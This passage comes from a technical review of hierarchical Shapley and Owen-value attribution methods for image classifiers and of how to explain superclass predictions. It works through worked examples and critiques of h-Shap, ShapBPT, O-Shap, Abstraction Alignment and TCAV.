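$$\Omega_i = \sum_{H}\sum_{S} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|H|}} \cdot \frac{1}{g\binom{g-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(Q_H \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_H \cup S)\bigr]$$

Here $H$ ranges over all sets of groups other than $i$'s, $Q_H$ contains every feature in the groups in $H$, and $S$ ranges over all sets of other features in $i$'s group. Each of the other groups is either wholly present or wholly absent, but the features in $i$'s group can be present in any combination.

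The weights must use the reciprocals of the binomial coefficients. He and colleagues write the inner weight in the equivalent form $|S|!\,(g-|S|-1)!/g!$, and Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, print the reciprocals directly. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, seem to print the coefficients without inverting them, in both the Owen formula and the ordinary Shapley formula. This is probably a typesetting error, but code copied from it would give wrong scores. With uninverted Shapley weights, the snow would score 5/3 and each dog part 2/3, a total of 3 for a classifier whose output is 1.

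*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes a two-step calculation that assigns each group its Shapley value and then divides that value among the group's members. The division is based on what each subset of members would receive if it replaced the whole group. It can't be based on the members' values alone, because the dog parts have no value without snow. Either part a or part b could replace the dog and still receive 1/2 in the game with snow. The two parts are interchangeable, so each gets half of the dog's 1/2.

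For a tree with several levels, Rashid and colleagues apply the same rule at each split. Let $T$ be a region, $Q$ the set of pixels already present from elsewhere in the image, and $T_j$ the one of $T$'s $m$ children that contains pixel $i$. Then

$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \sum_{U} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|U|}}\;\Omega_i(Q \cup Q_U,\; T_j)$$

where $U$ runs over all sets of the other children and $Q_U$ contains their pixels. The calculation starts with $Q$ empty and $T$ equal to the whole image. When it reaches a region that it does not split any further, it measures the effect of adding that region and shares it equally among the pixels:

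$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \frac{v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)}{|T|}$$

In the snow example, part a can be added with the snow absent or present at the top split, and with part b absent or present at the next. Each of these four combinations has a weight of 1/4. Adding a changes the output only when the snow is present and b is absent, so a scores 1/4, as before.

A patch of uniform colour in the heatmap may mean only that the method stopped splitting there and shared the credit equally among the pixels, not that each pixel matters equally.

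### What grouping saves

Exact Shapley values for 50 features need 2⁵⁰ model evaluations, or about 10¹⁵, while five groups need only 32. A hierarchy greatly reduces the number of combinations to evaluate for each feature. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, six features are split into groups of two, three and one. A feature in the group of two needs eight marginal contributions, compared with 32 for its ordinary Shapley value.

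Even so, evaluating a full tree takes too much computation for an image. If every region splits in two, each additional level multiplies the work by about four, because both halves need scores with the other half present and with it absent. Depths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 take 2, 10, 42 and 170 evaluations. A 256 by 256 pixel image needs a depth of 16 to reach single pixels, or nearly 3 billion evaluations. Practical methods therefore leave most of the tree unexplored, and the main question is which branches to open.

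The Partition Explainer in SHAP, a popular library for Shapley-based explanations, repeatedly cuts the image in half along its longer side until it has used a fixed number of model evaluations. The position of the cuts doesn't depend on the image's content, so isolating an object often takes many cuts, each of which requires more evaluations.

### h-Shap: searching quarters of the image

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) introduced h-Shap, an early solution first released in 2021. h-Shap divides the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 model evaluations. It discards quadrants that score at or below a threshold and repeats the process on the rest until they reach a minimum size. All the remaining pieces then receive equal scores.

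h-Shap needs at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ evaluations, where $n$ is the number of pixels and $k$ is the number of relevant pieces at the bottom of the tree. For a 1,024 by 1,024 image with one relevant pixel, that is at most 160 evaluations.

This efficiency relies on an assumption from multiple-instance learning that the correct output is 1 if at least one piece of the image contains the object, and 0 otherwise. For example, a blood smear counts as infected if a single cell is infected. Under this assumption, $k$ relevant pieces have Shapley values of $1/k$ each, so the equal scores are exact. An irrelevant quadrant can't contain a relevant piece, so it is safe to discard.

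The snow classifier breaks the assumption because it needs two things at once. If the top level of the tree separated the dog from the snow, both would score 1/2. The method would then test the dog's two parts with everything outside the dog masked. Neither part has any effect without snow, so the method would discard both and the snow would end up with all the credit.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks that suit it: finding a cross among other shapes in synthetic pictures, finding a stage of the malaria parasite in blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, and finding green traffic lights in street scenes. They computed the F1 score, which is highest when a heatmap covers the object and nothing else, on 600 synthetic pictures, 112 blood smears and 300 street scenes. h-Shap beat the other Shapley-based methods (SHAP's Partition, Gradient and Deep Explainers) on all three tasks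 and ran ten to a hundred times faster. Only Grad-CAM was faster than h-Shap, but its maps were less accurate.

The method failed on the malaria images when the minimum size dropped to 5 by 5 pixels. A fragment that small isn't recognisable as an infected cell, so no single fragment could trigger the output. A quadrant boundary can also cut through an object. Teneggi and colleagues suggested using trees that follow the content of the image, as the two methods from 2026 do.

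### ShapBPT: merging similar colours

ShapBPT starts with single pixels and merges neighbouring regions in pairs until one region covers the whole picture. The result is a binary partition tree, a structure that engineers originally developed for image coding. At each step, the method merges the pair of neighbours with the smallest value of

$$\text{dist} = (\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

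where all three quantities describe the merged region, and the squared colour range adds up the squared ranges of red, green and blue. The formula favours regions of even colour with compact outlines, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. In a test on 100 images, removing the colour term lowered the best overlap between heatmap and object by 24 per cent, while removing the perimeter term lowered it by about 4 per cent.

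Building the tree requires no model evaluations. ShapBPT then splits regions from the top down within a fixed budget of evaluations, using two each time it splits a region in a given context. Unlike h-Shap, it doesn't discard any regions. If it never splits a region, it spreads that region's score evenly over its pixels, so the total still equals the model's output.

Rashid and colleagues say the algorithm always opens the region with the highest total score. A torso whose fur and leg scores cancelled out would then stay closed, and the heatmap would show nothing there. The pseudo-code in their appendix instead opens regions in order of their weight in the formula. This avoids the problem but uses as much computation on the background as on the object.

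Seven experiments on ShapBPT used image classifiers, an object detector, a network that recognises facial attributes and a system that finds defects in photographs of hazelnuts. The comparisons included the Partition Explainer, LIME, Grad-CAM and several other gradient-based methods, with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations for the methods that use masking. Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT did best on insertion and deletion tests and on overlap with object outlines. But the Partition Explainer scored slightly higher on insertion for 574 photographs classified by a ResNet-50.

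One experiment replaced the neural network with an artificial model that returns the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. Each pixel contributes independently, so its exact Owen value is the same under every tree. ShapBPT still beat the Partition Explainer at equal budgets, which is good evidence that its tree needs fewer evaluations to find outlines. For a real network, the two trees can give different scores even with an unlimited budget, so we can't tell which scores are better from efficiency alone.

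Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four explanations for each of four pictures. ShapBPT came first in 51 per cent of the rankings, Grad-CAM in 33 per cent, LIME in 10 per cent and the Partition Explainer in 6 per cent. In pairwise tests, only ShapBPT's lead over the Partition Explainer was significant at the 5 per cent level. The students said they liked ShapBPT's crisp maps, though crisp maps can still misrepresent the model.

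### O-Shap: merging regions with similar scores

O-Shap uses the classifier to build the tree. It first finds edges in the picture with the Canny detector, a standard algorithm for finding sharp changes in brightness, and treats each enclosed area as a segment. It then runs the classifier on each segment with everything else masked, and merges neighbouring segments whose scores are close. Repeating this produces a tree of four or five levels, and O-Shap computes Owen values over that tree.

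Zhou and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs from 50 classes with object outlines. The table compares O-Shap with plain SHAP and h-Shap. Higher is better in every row except the last.

| Measure | O-Shap | SHAP | h-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap with the object | 0.338 | 0.278 | 0.225 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.569 | 0.566 | 0.478 |
| Bounding-box score | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.494 |
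| F1 | 0.417 | 0.402 | 0.411 |
| AUC | 0.587 | 0.559 | 0.573 |
| Seconds per image | 2.52 | 3.65 | 0.48 |

O-Shap does clearly better on overlap, slightly better on three other measures and clearly worse on bounding boxes. It also beat Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two other methods on every quality measure. However, overlap with the object is a poor measure of an explanation's quality when the classifier relies on the background, as the snow classifier does. Zhou and colleagues name a test that tracks the model's response as features change, the area over the perturbation curve, but don't include it in their results table. They compare their tree with rectangular and colour-based segments only through example heatmaps, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the tree. Neither they nor Rashid and colleagues compared O-Shap with ShapBPT.

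The claims about speed also need correcting. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a balanced hierarchy reduces the number of model evaluations from exponential to between the square and the cube of the number of pixels. For a 224 by 224 image, the square alone is 2.5 billion. No ResNet-50 can run that many evaluations in 2.52 seconds, so the software presumably stops at larger segments or takes samples. In their timings, going from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels multiplied O-Shap's time by ten and SHAP's by 2.6, although they describe O-Shap as scaling better than SHAP and the gradient methods. At the larger size, O-Shap took 3.19 seconds, compared with 1.32 for Integrated Gradients and 0.50 for h-Shap.

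### The T-property

Zhou and colleagues argue that Owen values are reliable only if the levels of the tree are consistent with each other. Their condition, the positive T-property, requires that if the model assigns a segment to a category, it also assigns any larger segment containing it to that category. For example, if the model classifies a segment showing a dog's face as "dog", it must also classify the parent segment as "dog". Rectangular grids can violate this condition because a rectangle may include enough clutter around the face to change the prediction.

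O-Shap takes the condition from *Deep Hierarchical Semantic Segmentation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), where it has a different meaning. There, each pixel is labeled with classes from a hierarchy, and a pixel labeled "bicyclist" must also be labeled "rider" and "human", which follows from the meanings of the words. O-Shap applies the condition to nested regions of a picture, where it becomes a claim about how a network reacts to masked images, and that claim can be false. Suppose a photograph shows a large dog and a small cat. The network may classify the cat's face alone as "cat", but not the whole photograph, which contains that face and is at the top of every tree.

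Zhou and colleagues give a proof that their merging procedure guarantees the property. The proof assumes that a merged segment scores the average of its parts. Neural networks don't generally behave that way, and neither does the snow classifier, whose three features each score 0 alone but score 1 together. The proof also requires every merge to join segments with similar scores, but the procedure continues until the whole picture is one segment, so it eventually has to join dissimilar ones.

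The snow classifier reveals a practical weakness too. All three features score 0 alone, so the merging rule has no reason to join the two dog parts rather than one dog part and the snow. The choice has large effects:

| Grouping | Part a | Part b | Snow | Dog total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley values) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| a with b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a with the snow | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

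In the last row, part b gets zero credit, although the classifier treats it exactly like part a. Part b always comes before or after the whole pair of a and snow, so it never completes the combination.

### Does the dummy axiom fail for images?

Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using Owen values instead of Shapley values. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so removing one pixel may not change the output as long as its neighbours remain. They conclude that the dummy axiom gives every pixel in an important region a score of about zero, and that the axiom should apply to groups instead.

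This misreads the axiom, which defines a dummy as a feature that changes nothing in any combination, including combinations without its neighbours. Part a of the dog is redundant when part b is present, but it raises the output when the snow is present and b is absent, so it is not a dummy, and its Shapley value is 1/6. The h-Shap result is a larger example of the same effect. If any one of 1,000 pixels suffices, each scores only 0.001, but together they still score 1. If every pixel in a region were a dummy, adding them one by one would never change the output, and the region as a whole would contribute nothing.

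Adopting the Owen value doesn't remove the ordinary dummy axiom either. He et al. list it among Owen's original 1977 axioms, under the name "null player property". O-Shap's replacement axiom requires every member of a group to score zero if the group never changes the output. For example, if a torso's fur always adds 0.6 and its legs always subtract 0.6, the torso as a whole has no effect. Under this axiom, both parts must score zero, but their Owen values are +0.6 and −0.6. The Owen value therefore violates the axiom that is supposed to characterize it uniquely.

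Symmetry between groups, another of Owen's axioms, is a better argument for group values. If two groups contribute equally to every combination of groups, they receive equal totals, however many features each contains. This suits concepts because the number of pixels or segments in a dog depends on the camera and the software. It also explains why the dog and the snow get 1/2 each when the classifier needs both. However, someone has to justify the choice of groups. In the last row of the table above, the Owen value satisfies all of Owen's axioms and still gives zero to a useful part of the dog.

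### From regions to named concepts

The trees in h-Shap, ShapBPT and O-Shap consist of unnamed regions. A node may be a quadrant, a patch of similar colour or a set of segments with similar scores. As with xAiTrees, a person has to supply the names, and the node closest to "head" may cover most of the head and a little snow. Each photograph also gets its own tree, with no "ear" node that recurs from one husky to the next, so scores for "ear" can't be averaged across photographs.

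The Owen formula works with any tree, including a part-whole hierarchy of named concepts. But it is hard to obtain masks that divide each parent without overlaps or gaps, as pooling also requires. Rashid and colleagues considered the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmenter, and found that its masks overlap and have no parent–child order. They suggest painting the masks from largest to smallest to remove overlaps, then merging neighbours into a tree. This tree would work with the formula, but its nodes would have no names.

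Li and colleagues' segmentation network is closer to what the task needs. It assigns each pixel to a single path through a hierarchy of labels, from most general to most specific, so its masks are disjoint at each level and nest automatically. Li and colleagues trained it on street scenes and human bodies, so a version for huskies would need training pictures with labelled ears, heads and torsos. Its mistakes would carry over into the group scores. The network also gives the same label to everything of one kind, so two dogs in a photograph would form a single region.

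A single tree can contain both named and unnamed regions. The upper levels could be named concepts, with dog divided into head and torso, and head into ears and eyes. Below them, a colour-based tree could divide each ear or torso into smaller patches. Scores for the named nodes would be comparable across photographs, and the patches would show where in the torso the evidence lies. Scoring only the named levels would take tens of evaluations for a handful of concepts.

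Owen values don't help with is-a relations. In a tree of regions, "husky" would be the only child of "dog", so the Owen formula would give both the same score.

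## Explaining a superclass instead of a single class

To explain "dog" instead of "husky", an attribution method takes as its output the combined probability of all the classes under "dog". For a superclass $G$ and a photograph $x$, that total is

$$P_G(x) = \sum_{c \in G} p_c(x)$$

Softmax treats the classes as mutually exclusive, so the sum is the classifier's probability that the photograph shows a member of $G$. *When Labels Have Structure* (2026) uses the same idea in a network with an output for every node of the hierarchy, where a node's total also includes its own probability. An ordinary classifier has outputs only for the most specific classes, so the sum includes only those.

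### Husky, malamute and cat

Suppose a classifier has three classes. The table gives its probabilities for a photograph of a husky with nothing hidden, with the eyes hidden, and with the fur hidden. The last two rows give the occlusion scores, which are the drops in probability from hiding each feature.

| | Husky | Malamute | Cat | Dog (husky + malamute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
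| Eyes hidden | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Fur hidden | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Score of the eyes | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the fur | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

The eyes matter most for "husky" and not at all for "dog", because hiding them only moves probability from one breed to the other. The fur matters most for "dog", since hiding it moves probability to "cat". Someone who looked only at the husky scores would wrongly conclude that the eyes are the classifier's main evidence for a dog.

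In both rows of scores, the value for "dog" is the sum of the values for "husky" and "malamute". This holds for any linear attribution method $A$, meaning one that gives a sum of outputs the sum of their maps:

$$A(P_G) = \sum_{c \in G} A(p_c)$$

Plain gradients, occlusion and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline are linear. Shapley values are also linear, by the linearity axiom, and so are Owen values with a fixed grouping of the pixels. With any of these methods, adding the existing maps for the breeds' probabilities gives the map for "dog". If only the "dog" map is needed, adding the probabilities first and explaining the total once takes less computation.

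Methods that discard negative values or take absolute values break the equality. If we discard the negative scores in the table before adding, the eyes get 0.20 for "dog", the same as the fur. If we add absolute values, the eyes get 0.40 and the fur 0.20, which reverses the correct order.

Because the probabilities of all classes sum to one, each feature's scores across all classes sum to zero. If every class is a dog or a cat, the "dog" map is therefore the "cat" map with the signs reversed, and the map for the root of the taxonomy is blank. By this measure, a classifier trained only on dog breeds would have no evidence for "dog". A superclass map shows what separates the superclass from the classifier's other classes, which may be less than what people mean by evidence for a dog.

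### Why adding logits answers a different question

Adding the breeds' logits instead is less suitable, even though attribution methods commonly explain logits. The sum of two logits is high when both classes score well, so it is closer to measuring "husky and malamute" than "husky or malamute". It also gives an implausible breed the same weight as a likely one. Suppose the logits are 10 for "husky", 0 for "pug" and 8 for "cat", and hiding a region changes them to 8, 3 and 8. The sum for the two dogs rises from 10 to 11, while the probability of "dog" falls from 0.88 to 0.50.

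The sum also leaves out the competing classes, so it can rise or fall when the probability of "dog" falls. In the husky example, if the "cat" logit is 2 in the full photograph, the two dog logits sum to 5.32. Hiding the fur lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.8 to 0.6. The resulting class probabilities are consistent with a "cat" logit that stays at 2 and a dog sum that drops to 3.40, but equally with a "cat" logit of 3 and a dog sum that rises to 5.40.

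For gradients, the exact relation between the two kinds of map is

$$\nabla P_G = P_G(1-P_G)\Bigl[\sum_{c \in G}\frac{p_c}{P_G}\nabla y_c \;-\; \sum_{k \notin G}\frac{p_k}{1-P_G}\nabla y_k\Bigr]$$

The bracket is the average logit map inside the superclass minus the average logit map outside it, with each class weighted by its probability. For "husky" alone, the bracket is the husky map minus the sum of 0.6 times the malamute map and 0.4 times the cat map. For "dog", it is 0.625 times the husky map plus 0.375 times the malamute map, minus the whole cat map. So evidence for "malamute" counts against "husky" but in favour of "dog".

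The factor in front of the bracket shrinks as the probability of the superclass approaches one. For "dog", the factor is 0.16 at a probability of 0.8 and 0.001 at 0.999. This affects superclasses more often than single classes, because a superclass's total probability is at least as high as that of any member. The log-odds, $\log\bigl(P_G/(1-P_G)\bigr)$, avoid the problem because their gradient is the bracket alone.

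Wang and Wang derived the single-class version of this relation in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. Nudging pixels along the gradient of a logit mainly raised that logit, while nudging them along the contrastive map raised the probability and the accuracy. Another test used bird photographs for which the classifier's second choice had a probability above 0.1. On average, the second choice had 0.288 of the top two classes' combined probability. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for the second choice raised this share to 0.461 with logit maps and 0.759 with probability maps.

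To get these results, Eriksson and colleagues had to remove the step in which Grad-CAM discards negative values. The logit maps for the two top classes also looked much alike. *CASE* (2025) measured this overlap across a validation set and found that, on the VGG network, the maps for the top two classes overlapped by more than half with most attribution methods. With such a method, "husky" and "dog" may get similar maps even when the classifier uses different evidence for them.

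### Reference frame and granularity

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) arranges the questions an explanation can answer along two axes. Granularity is whether the question concerns a single class ("why husky?") or a group of related classes ("why dog?"). The reference frame is pointwise if the explanation concerns one target and contrastive if it compares the target with an alternative ("why husky and not malamute?"). A contrastive question can also mix granularities, as in "why husky and not other dogs?".

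To adapt existing attribution methods, they change the function being explained. For a group, they explain the sum of the members' scores, and for a contrast, the target's score minus the alternative's. It is not entirely clear whether these scores are softmax probabilities or logits. Their metrics use probabilities, but the one method they write out in full, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM, uses logits. Using logits is harmless when comparing two single classes, but not when comparing a class with a group. Their "car" group has ten classes. If a region raised all ten logits by 1, the logit of "sports car" minus the sum of the other nine would fall by 8, even though the region doesn't help distinguish between the ten classes.

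The framework includes four metrics, all based on deletion. The researchers black out the most important 10 per cent of pixels, then 20 per cent, and so on up to 90 per cent, and take the area under the resulting curve. Let $x_\alpha$ be the photograph with a fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels blacked out, and let $\Delta_c = p_c(x) - p_c(x_\alpha)$ be the drop in the probability of class $c$. A bar denotes an average over a group. The metrics are then:

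- Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS), for "why $B$ and not $A$?": $\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\,[\,p_A(x_\alpha) - p_B(x_\alpha)\,]$
- Class Group Contrastivity (CGC), for "why $A$ and not the rest of its group $G$?": $\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\,[\tfrac12(\Delta_A - \bar\Delta_G)]$
- Pointwise Group Score (PGS), for "why $G$?": $\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\,[\,\bar\Delta_G\,]$
- Contrastive Group Score (CGS), for "why $G$ and not group $H$?": $\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\,[\tfrac12(\bar\Delta_G - \bar\Delta_H)]$

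The husky example shows what they reward. The table gives the bracketed value after hiding one feature, with "cat" treated as a group of one class.

| Metric | Question | Eyes hidden | Fur hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | Why husky and not malamute? | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| CGC | Why husky and not other dogs? | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| PGS | Why dog? | 0 | +0.10 |
| CGS | Why dog and not cat? | 0 | +0.15 |

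A map that ranks the eyes highest scores well on the two questions about "husky" but scores zero on the two about "dog". An ordinary deletion test on the husky probability would not show this difference.

The formulas have some weaknesses. CCS doesn't subtract the gap that existed before anything was hidden, so a mask that changed nothing would score −0.20 on the first question, or +0.20 if the two breeds swapped roles. PGS averages the drops across the group instead of adding them, so a total drop of 0.20 scores 0.10 in a group of two but only 0.02 in a group of ten.

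### Results on ImageNet groups

Elisha and colleagues grouped the ImageNet classes using WordNet. They assigned each class to a more general concept that covered at least five classes, such as "car" for sports cars, cabs and limousines. If a class had no such concept, they merged it with neighbouring groups until the group had five classes. If the merged group had no single parent concept, they named it by joining the names of its components. A map for one of these groups explains a list of classes rather than a recognisable concept.

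They tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base) and two vision transformers (ViT-Base and ViT-Small) on images from ImageNet, COCO and PASCAL VOC. Each type of network had five attribution methods. The total of ten counts Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which combines attributions from several layers, once for each type. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where higher is better:

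| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

IIA came first on every metric, network and dataset, though three of the four researchers had also helped to develop it. The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, so these results give little reason to choose a different method for each question. The user can instead change the output that the method explains.

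If the published PGS and CGS values are percentages, they can't come from the printed formulas. A group's probabilities sum to at most one, so the average drop over five or more classes can't exceed 20 per cent, and CGS has the same limit. Every published value is above 20. If the software added the drops instead of averaging them, this limit would disappear and the metric would match the total that the maps explain, but the paper doesn't describe this.

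Elisha and colleagues conclude from the higher PGS and CGS values that groups are easier to explain faithfully than single classes. However, the metrics measure different quantities, so a PGS of 46 and a CGC of 5 aren't comparable. The published tables report each metric only for maps made to explain what that metric evaluates. A better test would score both the ordinary "husky" map and the "dog" map on PGS, to see whether explaining the group improves the result.

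### Passing probabilities up a human hierarchy

A superclass map is based on the assumption that "dog" is a useful grouping for the classifier as well as for people. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) tests this using the classifier's errors and uncertainty. It assigns each node in a human hierarchy the total probability of the classes below it. Uncertainty between a husky and a malamute disappears at "dog", while uncertainty between an elephant and a mushroom remains until much higher up.

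The published pseudocode adds each child's value to every parent. If a node has two parents that share an ancestor, this counts the node's probability twice in that ancestor's total, as also happens with pooled pixel scores. Counting each class once, as the written definition requires, avoids this.

Boggust and colleagues define three metrics. Abstraction match is the average fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, when moving from a specific level $h$ to a more general level $g$:

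$$M(g,h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\bigl[H(V_{ih}) - H(V_{ig})\bigr], \qquad H(V) = -\sum_{v \in V} v\log v$$

where $D$ is the set of images and $V_{ih}$ contains the node values for image $i$ at level $h$. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03. Merging husky and malamute leaves 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.50, so the "dog" node resolves 51 per cent of the uncertainty. However, merging classes can never increase entropy, even when the grouping makes no sense. Putting the malamute with the cat would still resolve 33 per cent, so a high abstraction match means more if it clearly beats arbitrary groupings of the same size.

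Subgraph preference compares two parts $a$ and $b$ of the hierarchy, and is the share of images for which the largest value in $a$ exceeds the largest value in $b$:

$$P(a,b) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\max V_{ia} > \max V_{ib}\bigr]$$

Concept co-confusion measures how often the classifier gives probability to both of two concepts $k$ and $l$:

$$C(k,l) = \frac{\sum_{i \in D} H([v_{ik}, v_{il}])}{\sum_{i \in D} H([0.5, 0.5])}$$

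As printed, this formula is easy to misread. If one concept always gets 0.5 and another always gets zero, the pair scores 0.5, although the classifier never confuses them. The metric is more useful for finding pairs to inspect than for measuring how confused the classifier is.

### What the CIFAR-100 classifier confused

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images with 100 classes in 20 superclasses. The network classified 67.7 per cent of the test images correctly. In nearly half of all its decisions, but only 18 per cent of its mistakes, it was confident in either one class or, after moving up the hierarchy, one superclass. About half of its mistakes involved at least four separate concepts. For most errors, then, explaining the superclass instead of the class would not give the user an output the classifier was confident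 in.

The result varied a lot between branches. On images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up to "people" resolved 74 per cent of the uncertainty. "Trees" also worked well, but "medium mammals", "non-insect invertebrates" and "vehicles 2" did not. "Vehicles 2" did poorly largely because of how the dataset was built. Each CIFAR-100 superclass had to contain exactly five classes, so the dataset's designers divided the vehicles into two groups with no clear difference in meaning.

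For one image, the network split its probability between shark, whale and dolphin. CIFAR-100 puts sharks under "fish" and whales and dolphins under "aquatic mammals", so this counts as confusion between branches of the hierarchy. But the three look alike in small pictures, and a person might make the same mistake. As Boggust and colleagues point out, the remedy depends on the task. Someone who needs the biological distinction should look for better training data, while someone who only needs visual categories could change the hierarchy.

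These probabilities can also help us choose which node to explain. In interviews about language models, a researcher suggested answering with the most specific concept whose probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, this rule would select "dog" (0.8) over "husky" (0.5) in the husky example, so the map would explain "dog".

### Levels of abstraction that vision models miss

Output probabilities show only which classes a network confuses. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, examined networks' internal representations. They showed people three images at a time and asked which was the odd one out. For a network, they counted the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations. Random choices would agree with people's a third of the time.

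The resulting dataset, called Levels, has three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets contain broadly different things, fine triplets contain things from one category, and class-boundary triplets test where one category ends and another begins. According to a preprint of the same study (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), there were 473 participants, and the human figure below is the average agreement between one participant and the majority of the others.

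| Triplets | Networks before fine-tuning | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 89.2% |

Networks trained as classifiers did well at class boundaries, as they are trained to do. But one of them, a ViT-B, had the lowest coarse score, barely above chance. In that network, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

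*When Labels Have Structure* offers a plausible reason. If the training labels name only the most specific classes, adding up their probabilities to get those of the higher nodes doesn't change the training objective. The network is therefore penalized as much for mistaking a husky for a malamute as for mistaking it for a truck.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that fine-tuning can supply much of the missing structure. They adjusted a "teacher" model to match human judgements from an existing set of 4.7 million triplets. They then used the teacher to label ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures and trained other networks to reproduce those labels. Agreement on the coarse triplets rose to between 65.7 and 68.6 per cent. This is above the human figure because the networks were compared with the majority answer, which individual participants often didn't give. Images from the same WordNet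 category also moved closer together, and images of lizards moved towards those of other animals.

These findings don't show that WordNet is the right hierarchy, because the test measures agreement with people, who agreed with the majority only 62 per cent of the time on coarse triplets. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that human concepts may differ between individuals and cultures. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so a map of the fine-tuned version does not explain the original.

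### Reading a superclass map when the taxonomy doesn't fit

Even with a mismatch, the total probability for the superclass "fish" is a well-defined output of any classifier with fish among its classes, and a map can explain it faithfully. But it would be a mistake to read that map as showing how the network represents fish in general.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 0.40 for "shark", 0.35 for "whale" and 0.25 for "dolphin". The table shows how the scores change when we hide the shark's fin or the surrounding water.

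| | Shark | Whale | Dolphin | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fin hidden | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Water hidden | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

If "shark" is the only fish involved, the fin and the water both score 0.20 for "fish". But hiding the fin only moves probability from sharks to whales, so the fin scores 0 for the group "shark, whale or dolphin". Hiding the water halves the combined probability of these three sea animals, and the water scores 0.50 for the group. The biological taxonomy has no node for just these three classes, so a user who explained only its nodes would miss how much the classifier relies on the water.

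The formula for $P_G$ works for any set of classes, so the user can explain this group directly. Co-confusion scores can suggest which classes to combine, but someone still has to name the group. A group chosen because the classifier confuses its members will also resolve much of the uncertainty on the same images, so researchers should measure its abstraction match on new images. They can also group classes using the network's activations instead of its mistakes.

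The Levels results suggest treating superclass maps with more caution near the top of a taxonomy than near the bottom. Networks often group closely related things such as dog breeds the way people do, but they are less reliable at grouping distantly related things such as dogs and fish. A map for "dog" is therefore more likely than a map for "animal" to reflect a grouping the network has learned. Even so, the CIFAR-100 results differ so much between superclasses at the same level that each one needs its own check.

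## Scoring named concepts inside the network

Explaining "dog" by adding up the breeds works because the classifier has an output for each breed. It has no outputs for "fur" or "striped", so researchers look for those concepts in the activations of a hidden layer and then measure how much the class score depends on what they find.

### Turning labelled examples into a direction

Kim and colleagues take a concept's direction from the boundary of a linear classifier. *Visual-TCAV* more simply subtracts the average activations of the counterexamples from those of the concept pictures. If striped pictures average (5, 6) and random pictures average (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives the concept direction (0.6, 0.8). This method doesn't need many pictures. Cutting the examples of "striped" from 120 to 30 changed the concept's attribution by less than 0.01 on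 average.

A concept's direction also depends on the counterexamples used to train it. A "husky" direction trained against random photographs, few of which contain dogs, will capture much of what separates any dog from furniture and landscapes. It will capture what separates huskies from malamutes and pugs if the counterexamples are other breeds. Kim and colleagues train closely related concepts against each other in this way, for example "striped" against "dotted" and "meshed". In a hierarchy, the choice of counterexamples partly determines whether a direction describes only the child concept or its parent as well.

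### TCAV's score for a whole class

Kim and colleagues' method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), appeared at a conference in 2018, and many later methods build on it. It takes the derivative of the class score along the concept direction $v$ for every picture in a class, and reports the share of pictures for which the derivative is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : \nabla y_k(x) \cdot v > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

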